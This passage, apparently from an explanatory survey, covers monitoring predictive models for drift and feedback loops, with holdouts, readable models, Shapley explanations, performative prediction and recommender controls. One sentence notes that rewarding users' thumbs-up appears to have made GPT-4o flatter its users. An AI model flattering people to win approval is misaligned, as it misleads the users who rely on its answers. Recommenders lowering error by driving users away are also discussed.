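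All the procedures use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. If the PPV should be at least 60 percent, each flagged patient who doesn't return adds 0.6 to the sum, and each one who does subtracts 0.4. At a PPV of exactly 60 percent, these changes average zero. If the PPV falls to 50 percent, the sum grows by an average of 0.1 per flagged patient. Since nobody knows when a decline began, the chart uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum. It raises an alarm when this sum passes a limit set high enough to keep false alarms rare.

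In simulations, patients' risks changed suddenly at the 500th patient. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm, partly because the PPV had already dropped when clinicians began to use the model. In other cases, it was among the slowest. Of the methods that adjusted for treatment, the criterion for extreme risks consistently detected the change best. Randomized data sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with follow-up, the less common treatment, but slowed it when the change affected outcomes without follow-up.

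Feng and colleagues conclude that using the criterion for extreme risks with ordinary data would be a reasonable choice for this hospital. This depends on exchangeability, which nobody can verify from the data. The alternatives that use ordinary data also require positivity, which becomes less likely to hold as the model becomes more accurate, because clinicians who trust it will follow it more consistently.

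### Holdouts

A more direct way to separate outside drift from auto-induced shift is to keep a randomly chosen holdout of users away from the model. Outside drift should affect the holdout as much as everyone else, while the model should affect only the people exposed to it. For example, a news site could show a holdout of readers the same front page every day and give everyone else a personalized feed.

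| Group | Share of moderates at the start | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Readers with the personalized feed | 50% | 30% |
| Holdout | 50% | 42% |

The share of moderates fell by 8 points in the holdout, which estimates the drift from outside causes, such as an election campaign. The remaining 12 points of the 20-point fall estimate the effect of the feed. Without the holdout, the site's operators would know only the 20-point total. If 1,000 readers remain in the holdout, the margin of error for the share of moderates among them is about 3 points. The 12 points may also include a combined effect of the feed and outside causes, for example if the feed drives moderates away only during a campaign.

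*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes holdouts for medical risk scores. One of its examples is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. As with the hospital alerts described earlier, a new score fitted to the records of treated women could underestimate the risk without treatment. Doctors would treat women in the holdout according to best practice, without a score. Women who received a score but no aspirin could not replace the holdout, because the score helped determine who went without aspirin.

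A holdout can also expose a problem that ordinary monitoring would miss. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50 percent if untreated and 10 percent if treated. If doctors treat patients in proportion to their scores, the score might settle at 30 percent. The patient would then receive a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30 percent, so the score would look correct. Similar patients in a holdout would reveal the untreated risk of 50 percent.

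A holdout puts the people in it at a disadvantage, since their doctors have less information when deciding whom to treat. A small holdout harms fewer people but gives less precise estimates, especially for rare outcomes. If 3 percent of women develop the condition, a holdout of 1,000 women will contain only about 30 cases.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to have a holdout, because an inaccurate score would then affect the whole population. Under their assumptions, the total harm from using holdouts grows with the population to the power of two thirds, so a population eight times as large has only four times the harm. But this argument only concerns total harm, and a woman in the holdout who develops pre-eclampsia may reasonably object that she was harmed for other people's benefit.

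Some organizations already use holdouts. In the 2025 focus groups, a team at a financial technology company told Leest and colleagues that it makes predictions for part of its traffic without acting on them. Other teams knew that their interventions hid outcomes but could not withhold those interventions because of regulation or business risk.

Holdouts also become contaminated when people influence one another. If moderates leave the news site because of their feeds, their friends in the holdout may lose interest and leave too. Suppose this accounts for 3 of the 8 points lost in the holdout. Outside drift is then 5 points and the feed's effect is 15, but the comparison still gives 8 for drift and 12 for the feed. Assigning whole towns to the holdout would reduce the contamination. But readers in the same town tend to resemble one another, so ten towns with thousands of readers can give a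 much less precise estimate than the same number of readers chosen individually.

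## How intelligible models help people notice drift

A statistical alarm rarely shows which of a model's learnt patterns has stopped working. If Weld and Bansal are right that intelligibility helps people tell when a model is failing to generalize, looking inside the model should help. Their claim covers several tasks, and the evidence for each is different. People can read a model before deployment to look for patterns that won't last, compare explanations of its outputs while it is in use, and trace lost accuracy to its causes after an alarm.

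### Models that people can read term by term

A linear model is easy to read because each input has a single weight, but it is often inaccurate because few real relationships are straight lines. A generalized additive model also adds up separate contributions, but it lets each one follow a curve. A version called GA²M adds terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a shape function, a curve that shows how much one input contributes at each of its values. Each fᵢⱼ gives the extra contribution of two inputs together, which a reader can view as a heat map. For a yes-or-no outcome, g puts the sum on the log-odds scale.

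*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a GA²M fitted to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. The model had a curve for each of 46 inputs and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the readable model was no less accurate than the others here.

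Anyone can check a prediction by adding up its terms. A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10 percent. Being 86 adds about 0.35, which raises the risk to 13.6 percent. If a history of asthma then subtracted 0.5 (an invented figure), the risk would fall to 8.7 percent.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia, which makes no sense to a doctor. But the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

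The model was meant to help decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. Suppose 5 percent of asthma patients die with immediate intensive care and 20 percent without it. A hospital following a model that predicts 5 percent would send them home, where their risk is 20 percent. The table shows the average squared error of two possible predictions, before and after the hospital acts on the lower one.

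| Predicted risk for asthma patients | Error on the old test data | Error once they lose the extra care |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.183 |
| 20% | 0.070 | 0.160 |

The dangerous model scores better on the test because the test patients received the same quick care as the training patients. Acting on the model's prediction would cause a concept shift, since patients with the same records would die more often than before.

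Researchers first found the asthma pattern in the 1990s, in a project that compared several kinds of model for this task. A rule-learning system produced a rule linking asthma to lower risk. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers rejected them as too risky for patients. They knew how to correct the asthma error but worried about similar errors that they couldn't see. For example, a network might predict a lower risk for pregnant women if they, too, had received quicker care.

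With a GA²M, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it. Each term averages zero over the training data, so deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. But deletion only makes asthma irrelevant to the prediction, when it actually raises the risk for untreated patients. Weld and Bansal suggest adding an input that records whether a patient has recently seen a lung specialist, so the model can separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the care.

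### What readers can miss or misread

Caruana and colleagues already knew about the asthma pattern when they fitted the new model, so it is weaker evidence than their other findings. The model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, which nobody in the earlier project had noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they did not confirm it.

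They also found a gap in the heart-rate data. The recorded rate was 0 for 91 percent of patients, apparently because staff entered 0 for any rate they considered normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital began to record the actual rates, most patients would have values absent from the model's training data. They noticed this danger from the odd shape of the curve, since a test on the old records could not reveal it.

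Readers can disagree about what a curve means, such as one that shows predicted risk dropping for patients over 100. Weld and Bansal suggest that doctors may treat people more aggressively once they reach that age, in which case the pattern will last until care changes. Caruana and colleagues think the drop is probably an accident of having so few patients that old, in which case it will fail on the next group of patients. They also warn that the curves show correlations, and that adding or removing an input would change some of the others.

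Reading a whole model also becomes impractical as models grow. The same researchers built a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. It was as accurate as boosted trees, but the paper explains its predictions for only three patients instead of going through every term. Sorting terms by importance helps, although a term that affects only a small group may rank low and still be dangerous for that group.

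A simpler model can mislead the people who read it. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model gave more weight to irrelevant inputs, so someone reading it would have found patterns that did not exist.

### Shapley values

When a model is too complex to read, engineers can use a post hoc explanation, which is a simplified account of an output, produced after the model is trained. A common kind divides the output among the inputs using Shapley values, which come from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when that input becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could become known.

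Suppose a model gives a sickness score of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. Half of all patients have each symptom, independently, so the average score is 20. For a patient with both, learning about the fever first raises the expected score from 20 to 40, and learning about the cough then raises it to 80. In the other order, the cough adds 20 and the fever adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of 30, and together they account for the patient's 60 points above average.

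With many inputs, there are too many possible orderings to calculate Shapley values by checking each one. Lundberg and colleagues found a fast, exact method for models built from decision trees, which made it practical to calculate these values for every case and track them over time.

### Tracking each input's effect on the error

Lundberg and colleagues divided the model's error, instead of its prediction, among its inputs. A negative value means an input makes predictions more accurate, and a positive value means it makes them less accurate. They tested this on records of 147,000 hospital procedures with 2,185 inputs. They trained a model on the first year of records to predict how long a procedure would take, then used the next three years to simulate deployment.

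Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the overall error because only a small share of procedures took place in those rooms. The chart for room 6 clearly showed its effect change from helping accuracy to harming it. A monitor that only counted how often each room appeared would also have missed the swap if staff used both rooms equally often.

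The charts also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. Soon after the simulated launch, errors linked to general anaesthesia rose sharply. The researchers traced the rise to a temporary fault in one hospital's records that had left the anaesthesia field blank. The other problem was a concept shift involving a procedure for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The input that identified this procedure improved the model's predictions at first but gradually made them worse, because new catheters and specialized staff had made the procedure faster.

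In both cases the chart showed which input to investigate, and people at the hospital supplied the reason. The method requires outcomes, which are available here as soon as a procedure ends. Lundberg and colleagues don't report how often their charts would raise false alarms. Testing each of the 2,185 inputs separately at the usual 5 percent level would flag about 109 even if nothing had changed.

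### Comparing explanations before outcomes arrive

Explanations of a model's predictions can be computed without knowing the outcomes. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied a model that predicts which emergency patients in Southampton, England, will need admission to hospital. They trained it on pre-pandemic attendances. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 on later pre-pandemic attendances to 0.826 during the pandemic. Average precision, another common measure, rose, but only because a larger share of patients needed admission.

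Each week, the researchers calculated what share of the model's predictions came from each input. Respiration rate and the way patients arrived became more important in March 2020, before the weekly AUROC had fallen by more than chance would explain. The paper suggests that hospitals could use such changes as a sign to retrain a model before it gets much worse.

This is a single, very large event. The raw records already showed that far fewer people were walking into the department, and the study did not test whether Shapley values would have revealed the change sooner than a simple count. The shares also add up to one for each patient, so when one input's share rises, others must appear less important even if the model uses them as before.

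In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a formal test. They calculate Shapley values for old and new cases and train a second model to tell the two sets apart. If the second model does no better than chance, they conclude that the original model is treating new cases much as it treated old ones. If the second model does better, its weights show which inputs account for the difference.

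They compared this with monitoring inputs or predictions:

- When an input that the model didn't need changed, a test of the inputs raised an alarm and the explanations stayed the same.
- When two inputs became slightly correlated, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests of each input alone found nothing. The same tests on the Shapley values found an overwhelming difference. Methods that examine the inputs jointly could also detect this change.
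- When two inputs swapped ranges in a model that adds them together, the distribution of predictions stayed the same but the explanations changed.

In the last example, the true outcome was still the sum of the two inputs, so the model was as accurate as before. An alarm would have detected a real change in the explanations, but that change did not mean the model was failing.

The researchers also trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict who commutes for more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data from across the United States. The explanations changed least for California and most for Puerto Rico, where citizenship status contributed most to the difference. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect concept shift or predict a loss of accuracy, and they leave open whether it would work for images or text.

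### A drift detector that names the inputs

Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, propose a detector called TRIPODD that uses outcomes and so can respond to concept shift. For each input, it works as follows:

1. Measure how much the model's error falls when it can use that input, in combination with various sets of the other inputs.
2. Do this for an old window of data and a new one, and take the largest difference between the two.
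3. Shuffle the windows together 100 times to find out how large a difference chance would produce.
4. Declare drift if the real difference is larger, and name the input as part of the explanation.

In one test, the outcome was originally 1 if exactly one of two inputs was 1, or if a third input was 1. After the drift, the second input no longer mattered. TRIPODD correctly identified the inputs involved, while two older methods that compare only the distributions of inputs identified none of them. In another test, people labelled messages as interesting or not, and their interest switched from space to medicine. TRIPODD picked words related to both topics, while one of the older methods picked words about baseball.

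To measure detection on real data, Panda and colleagues retrained a model after each alarm and compared its average accuracy over time.

| Dataset | TRIPODD | Best competing detector |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 77.6% | 74.7% |
| Weather | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Power supply | 72.6% | 72.3% |
| Airlines | 57.2% | 59.7% |

The paper describes TRIPODD as consistently the best, but it was behind on the airline data and on two simulated datasets with unequal classes. Nobody knows when drift occurred in the real datasets, so these figures measure how useful the retraining was, not how many alarms were correct. Still, the results suggest that engineers can get an explanation with each alarm without giving up much accuracy.

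### Dividing lost accuracy among its causes

After an alarm, engineers need to know which change reduced the model's performance most. In the earlier example of a classifier whose cases came from two groups, accuracy fell from 92.5 to 79 percent. The calculation attributed 7.5 points of the loss to the new mix of groups and 6 to the new outcomes in group A, but this split depends on applying the new mix first.

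| Order of changes | Loss from the new mix | Loss from the new outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 7.5 | 6 |
| Outcomes first | 4.5 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 7.5 |

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) use this average, again a Shapley value, with changes in the data taking the place of inputs. They reweight the old cases to estimate accuracy when only some of the changes have happened. The number of combinations doubles with each possible change, so ten changes give 1,024, and longer lists require approximations.

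The average divides the blame evenly, but a repair would recover a different amount. Correcting the model for the new outcomes in group A would raise accuracy from 79 to 85 percent, a gain of 6 points rather than the average of 7.5. The gain from correcting one problem while the others remain is more useful for choosing between repairs.

The method also requires engineers to know which variables cause which. Suppose a model estimates the severity of an illness from a blood test, and it loses accuracy when both severity and test results rise. The loss comes from a change in how ill people are if the illness raises the test result, but from a change in the substance being measured if that substance makes people ill. Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical example in which the loss is identical in both cases, and point out that the data alone generally can't show which explanation is right.

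The method assumes that engineers have recorded every relevant variable. This is a problem in a feedback loop because one of those variables is how people responded to the model. If a hospital doesn't record which patients received extra care after an alert, engineers could mistake a change caused by the alert for a change in the disease.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

People don't always draw the right conclusion from an explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 people, many of whom estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Only some participants could see how the model calculated its answer. Seeing a simple model's workings made people better at predicting its output. But people who could see the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large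 mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

This matters for drift because covariate shift brings in more cases that would have been unusual during training. The finding also separates the ability to predict a model's response from the ability to notice an unusual case, which the case for intelligibility tends to combine. A person may know exactly how a model will respond to a third bathroom and still not notice that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is strange. However, the participants were not professionals monitoring a model they knew well, so the result may not apply to an experienced engineer or doctor.

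In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on artificial cues, so that the models would fail once the cues disappeared. The post hoc explanations they tested did not reliably reveal a cue to someone who didn't already know what to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some explanations also indicated that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

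Explanations can also make people less critical. Weld and Bansal cite research by Koehler which found that people consider a claim more likely to be true simply because it comes with an explanation. They also note that people prefer simple explanations, even to more probable ones. Lundberg and colleagues found that 33 people divided credit among symptoms in very simple models much as Shapley values do. This shows that Shapley values seem natural to people, but that could reassure them when they should be suspicious.

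The successes in this section mostly involve tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as asthma or operating room 6, and experts who knew what to expect of them. The failures involve unusual cases and cues that nobody expected, and drift can introduce both. Explanations are therefore more useful for investigating a suspected problem than for guaranteeing that there isn't one.

### What a clear model leaves out about its users

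Even a perfect explanation of a recommender doesn't show how its users have changed. Suppose a feed adds 0.2 points to a cooking video's score for each cooking video a person watched in the past week. If someone goes from watching 5 a week to watching 15, the contribution rises from 1 point to 3. The explanation is accurate both times, whether the person always loved cooking and the feed has only now started showing them cooking videos, or the feed created the taste.

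Comparing explanations over time reveals some changes in behaviour. In Southampton, the model came to rely more on how patients arrived because fewer people were walking in. But the researchers had to draw on their knowledge of the pandemic to explain this, because the model didn't show the cause. However simple its model, a platform would need a comparison such as a holdout group to find out whether its feed caused a change in its users.

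### Published models and strategic behaviour

A model that staff can read is easier for applicants to exploit if they can read it too. Strategic classification is the study of models whose subjects know or can guess the rule and change their inputs to get a better decision. The imaginary lender who approved loans by footwear had this problem when every applicant wore Oxfords.

A common way to simulate such behaviour is to move each person's inputs in the direction that raises their score fastest:

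new x = old x + ε∇f(x)

Here ∇f(x) measures how much a small change in each input affects the score, and ε sets how far people move. If a credit score gives two points for each year at the same job and one for each bank account, people change the first input twice as much as the second. These changes are harmless if they make people more likely to repay, but not if people only open extra accounts to look reliable.

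A bank could respond by publishing one model and using another. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, extend the theory of performative prediction to this case. People respond to the published model, θ_D, while the bank makes decisions with a hidden one, θ_M. The bank's risk is

DPR(θ_D, θ_M) = E[L(z; θ_M)], where z comes from D(θ_D)

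One of their examples has two equally large groups of borrowers, whose repayment depends partly on the published prediction. Suppose 70 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second would repay if predictions had no influence, and repayment rises or falls by 2 percentage points for every 10 points that the published prediction is above or below 50 percent.

| Policy | Published predictions | Predictions in use | Actual repayment | Squared error |
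|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, performatively stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| One model, performatively optimal | 83% and 17% | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |
| Two models | 100% and 0% | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 0.160 |

The bank gains by publishing an exaggerated model, which makes borrowers more predictable, and then using an accurate one. Part of the gain comes from the second group, whose repayment rate falls from 25 to 20 percent. The table limits published predictions to between 0 and 100 percent. The paper's own solution allows predictions outside that range and lowers the error further, but no borrower would believe a 150 percent chance of repayment.

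An institution that publishes one model and decides with another can never do worse than if it used a single model for both, since it could always make the two the same. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, using two models is strictly better whenever the best single model is not also stable. They confirmed the advantage in a simulation with real credit records, where applicants adjusted their details to suit the published model and the bank decided with the other.

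They also added a penalty for the difference between the two models, to represent the risk that users would find out and leave. A large enough penalty removed the gain, but penalties that left the bank with acceptable accuracy also left a large difference between the models. The researchers conclude that self-restraint would not protect users and that regulation is necessary. The simulated applicants never learnt from their own rejections that the published model was false. The paper leaves repeated use, which might teach people this, to future work.

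If an institution publishes one model but makes decisions with a hidden one, outsiders who check the published model for drift are checking the wrong model. A bank could retrain its hidden model every month while the published one stayed the same, and the explanations applicants received would still look stable.

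## Ways to weaken or redirect the loop

Engineers can rarely eliminate a feedback loop, because most models are useful only if people act on their predictions. But engineers can change which data they collect and what they train the model to achieve. Users can also take back some of the choices a recommender makes for them, and laws can require companies to look for harm and reduce it.

### Exploration

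A model that never shows an article or approves a type of borrower gets no data that could correct that decision. Exploration means using a small share of decisions to try options the model would not choose. The simplest version picks at random, perhaps one time in twenty. Other versions favour the options the model is least certain about, because their outcomes are the most informative.

In the earlier example, a bank's model predicts a 15 percent default risk for applicants whose true risk is 5 percent. If the bank approved 200 of them at random, about 10 would default. The bank would then estimate their risk at 5 percent, with a margin of error of 3 points. That is safely below its cutoff of 10 percent, so it would start lending to the group. If the model had been right, about 30 would have defaulted, and the bank would have accepted those losses to learn that its policy was correct.

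Exploration does much less harm on a news site than in a hospital. If readers click on 20 percent of the highest-ranked articles and 5 percent of random ones, giving one place in twenty to random articles lowers the average click rate from 20 to 19.25 percent. In a hospital, a random decision could injure a patient, so exploration is acceptable only when doctors don't know which treatment is better.

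Exploration supplies missing outcomes, but it doesn't prevent the system from changing people. It can also make a system better at pursuing a bad goal. If Luo and colleagues are right about the campaign that used celebrities to encourage people to go to bed, it worked as accidental exploration. The recommender learnt that some people liked celebrity videos, and those people spent more time on the app.

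### Inverse-probability weighting

Engineers can also correct the data they already have with the weighting method from the readmission example, which counts unlikely records more heavily. For each reader i, let pᵢ be the probability that the system shows them an article. Let oᵢ be 1 if they saw it and 0 if not, and let yᵢ be 1 if they clicked and 0 if not. With n readers, the estimated click rate if everyone saw the article is

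(1/n) Σᵢ oᵢyᵢ / pᵢ

Dividing by pᵢ makes up for similar readers who didn't see the article, so the estimate is right on average.

Suppose a site shows each of 1,000 readers either a cooking article or a travel article. Half the readers are travel fans, who would click on the travel article 30 percent of the time. The others would click on it 10 percent of the time. Both groups would click on the cooking article 22 percent of the time. The site shows the travel article to half of the fans and a tenth of the others.

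| | Cooking | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who saw it | 700 | 300 |
| Clicks | 154 | 80 |
| Clicks divided by views | 22% | 26.7% |
| Weighted estimate | 22% | 20% |

For the travel article, the 75 clicks from fans count twice and the 5 clicks from others count ten times, which gives 200 clicks per 1,000 readers. Dividing clicks by views makes travel look more popular because most of its viewers were fans. A site that used clicks per view to choose one article for everyone would choose the wrong one.

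The method becomes unreliable when readers have a small probability of seeing an article. If each of n readers has probability p of seeing the article and would click on it at rate q, the variance of the estimate is (q/p − q²)/n. The table uses q = 20 percent and n = 1,000.

| Chance of seeing the article | Expected views | Weight of each click | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 3.7 points |
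| 10% | 100 | 10 | 8.7 points |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 28 points |

In the last row, the estimate is based on about two clicks, and one more would raise it by 10 points. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this. A cap of 20 would reduce the margin of error in that row to about 5.5 points, but the estimate would then average 4 percent instead of 20 percent.

Weighting can't help if an item has zero probability of being shown, as is the case for everything below the cutoff in a system that always shows the top-ranked items. It therefore usually needs some exploration. If a site with 5,000 articles gives one place in twenty to a random article, each article has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being randomly chosen for a given place, so engineers have to pool data from similar articles to learn anything. The weights also correct only for who saw what. If the feed has made readers more interested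 in travel, the weighted estimate will still include that increase.

### Minimizing performative risk directly

Better data still leave the problem that retraining fits a model to the present population and ignores how the next model will change it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show how bad the result can be. In their example, deploying a model with parameter θ produces the outcome z = εθ, and the loss is

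−βθz + ½γθ²

When β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.6, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.6, so θ approaches the stable value of 0. But the performative risk is −0.1θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining leads to the worst model available. If θ can be anything from −10 to 10, the best models are at the two ends, with a risk of −10.

Developers could instead search for the model with the lowest performative risk. This is much easier if the risk is convex, because the search then can't get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point. Miller and colleagues prove that the risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining to converge. The proof also assumes that the data from a model halfway between two others are no harder to predict, on average, than an equal mixture of the data from those two. For some kinds of response, the risk is convex however strongly people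 react. With squared-error loss, this is true of an election forecast that shifts the margin of victory in proportion to the model's parameters.

Developers could run a simple search by deploying slightly different models and moving towards whichever has the lowest risk, but this is slow. Miller and colleagues propose a faster method with two stages. Developers first deploy several models to estimate how people respond, and then use that estimate to calculate the best model.

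In the earlier example of the running app, the developers could give some users a forecast of 0 hours and others a forecast of 2 hours. The first group would run 1 hour on average with a variance of 1, and the second 2 hours with a variance of 0.8. Fitting straight lines to the average and the variance gives the formula for performative risk used earlier, which is lowest at a forecast of 2.2 hours, whereas retraining would have stopped at 2.

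The developers have to give some people forecasts that they know are poor, and the answer depends on correctly modeling how users respond to the forecast. Suppose users never run more than 2 hours on average, whatever the forecast, while the variance falls as before. A straight-line model would still recommend a forecast of 2.2, but the true risk there would be 0.410, compared with 0.400 at the stable forecast.

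### Lower risk through steering

An even more serious problem is that performative risk counts only errors, so a system can lower it by changing people or driving them away. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups of users. The correct prediction is 1 for the first group, which makes up 70 percent of users, and 0 for the second. The model makes one prediction for everyone, and users gradually leave if their group has the larger error.

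The best prediction for the starting mix is 0.7, which gives an average squared error of 0.21. The second group has the larger error, so its share falls from 30 to 26 percent. If each new model fits the current mix, the second group is gone after six rounds. The average error is then zero, so the final model is both performatively stable and performatively optimal, although nearly a third of the original users have left.

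A common remedy is to penalize differences in error between groups or to give more weight to the group with the larger error. Jin and colleagues show that standard versions of both can prevent retraining from converging, and they propose modified versions that reduce the unfairness and still allow convergence. The modified versions can protect a group from being driven out, but they don't detect whether the people who remain have changed. The penalties on preference shift described earlier address such changes more directly, but they rely on preference estimates that nobody can check.

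### Ranking for diversity

A recommender can keep its predictions of engagement and still avoid filling a feed with near copies of the same item. One standard method chooses items one at a time, giving each candidate the score

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already chosen

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much relevance counts. Suppose a cooking video is already in first place. Another cooking video has a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first, while a travel video has a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.1. With λ at 0.7, the cooking video scores 0.35 and the travel video scores 0.53, so the travel video comes next.

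*How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Ziegler and colleagues in which people valued recommendations more as diversity increased, up to a point, and then less. It also cites a study by Munson and Resnick in which some people were happy with lists of political articles they mostly agreed with and others were not. A single value of λ for everyone will therefore give some people more variety than they want and others less.

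The method also depends on how engineers define similarity, because a feed can cover ten topics from a single political viewpoint. When Ghasemian and colleagues told language models to broaden the range of topics and viewpoints, political diversity at the top of the list rose only to about the level of YouTube's own order. If people ignore the added items, a recommender that treats a missing click as dislike will rate those items as less relevant after retraining, which counteracts the diversity rule.

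### Ranking by what people say they value

Platforms can also ask people what they value. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes how some companies ask users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and use the predictions as one input to the ranking.

Milli and colleagues tried something similar in the Twitter study described earlier, reordering posts by how much users said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility to the other side. But people also tended to want posts from their own side, so this ranking might strengthen echo chambers. Nobody used the reordered feed over time, so the live experiment by Stray and colleagues is better evidence of how a different feed affects people. Its effects on dislike of the other party were small. One of its feeds favoured posts that people in both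 parties approved of, which uses stated approval without simply giving each side more of its own views.

Whether users' stated opinions help depends on what they are asked and when. A thumbs-up right after a chatbot's answer is a stated opinion, and rewarding it seems to have helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. Asking people a week later whether a conversation was useful might avoid some of this, but the answers would arrive more slowly and fewer people would reply. A system that maximizes favorable answers can still score higher by changing what people value.

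### Giving readers control over a news recommender

Liu and colleagues tested whether people would leave a filter bubble if they could see it and change it. In late 2021, they recruited 102 Americans, who each spent about an hour voting for or against 30 political news articles. Half could only vote. The other half could also see the political leaning and topics of the articles the system ranked highest for them, and could move sliders to change both. The sliders could substantially change the ranking, because 60 percent of an article's score came from how well it matched this profile of leaning and topics.

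The researchers measured how extreme the top 200 articles were on a scale from 0 (centrist) to 2 (strongly partisan). The table shows the average change for people who started with low, medium or high scores.

| Starting score | Votes only | Votes and sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Medium | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| High | −0.01 | −0.40 |

People with sliders moved further. Those with partisan recommendations mostly chose milder ones, while those with mild recommendations chose slightly more partisan ones. The differences between the columns are significant at the usual 5 percent level, but none meets the stricter threshold the researchers calculated to account for testing four hypotheses on each measure.

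Political diversity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.17 with sliders and by 0.16 without them. This is compatible with the drop in extremeness, because replacing an equal mix of all five political positions with only centrist articles lowers extremeness from 1.2 to 0 and diversity from 1 to 0. In this study, control moved many people's filter bubbles towards the centre without making them more politically diverse.

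Participants without sliders at first agreed that they had seen diverse views, but many changed their minds when they saw a chart of the articles' political leanings. Participants with sliders felt they had learnt more about how recommenders work but enjoyed the system less, perhaps because it took more effort. An hour is too short to tell whether people would keep adjusting the sliders as the recommender learnt from their votes.

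### Feeds that don't learn from clicks

Bonsai, the system that El Malki and colleagues built at Princeton University, goes further by leaving a user's own clicks out of the ranking. The user describes a feed in ordinary language, such as one that includes research on quantum computing and excludes outrage. A language model suggests sources and rules, which the user can edit. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against those rules and removes any that score 0. The user also chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity count.

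Fifteen users of the social network Bluesky tried a tool that builds feeds from users' instructions for a median of 11 days in summer 2025 and created 36 feeds. Reviewers who compared a sample of posts with the instructions judged 70 percent to be relevant and said that 7 percent should have been excluded. One participant was glad to be able to like or reply to a post without worrying about being shown more posts like it. Keeping likes and replies from influencing the feed would prevent the problem suspected on X, where arguing with a post may lead the algorithm to show similar ones.

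Participants also found building a feed more work than they were used to. All but one were academics, and there was no comparison group, so the study shows that such feeds can work for motivated people but not that most people would want one. Some participants were already happy with their engagement-based feeds. Bonsai also doesn't remove the loop entirely. Its popularity score counts other people's likes, replies and reposts, so posts that spread well elsewhere still have an advantage if the user gives popularity much weight.

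### When instructions and clicks conflict

Large platforms have begun to accept written instructions while continuing to learn from behaviour. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook introduced a prompt in October 2026 in which users can describe what they want to see. Users can also add or remove interests the system has inferred, and Facebook may ask them why they marked a post as "Interested" or "Not interested". Recommendations change immediately.

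Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that Meta, Facebook's owner, combines these instructions with its existing signals, and asks what should happen when the two conflict. His example is someone who reads about an illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness.

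If a recommender treats a user's instruction as one more signal, later behaviour can cancel it. Suppose removing a topic takes 3 points off its score and each later click on it adds half a point. After six clicks, the instruction has no effect, and the user isn't told. Two participants in the Bonsai study complained that they had told X or Bluesky to show them less of something and kept seeing it.

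Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one article about an earthquake, for example, shouldn't end a month-long pause on disaster videos. A softer request to see less of something could still adapt to later behaviour, if the platform says so. He also wants people to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and to know what the platform will show instead.

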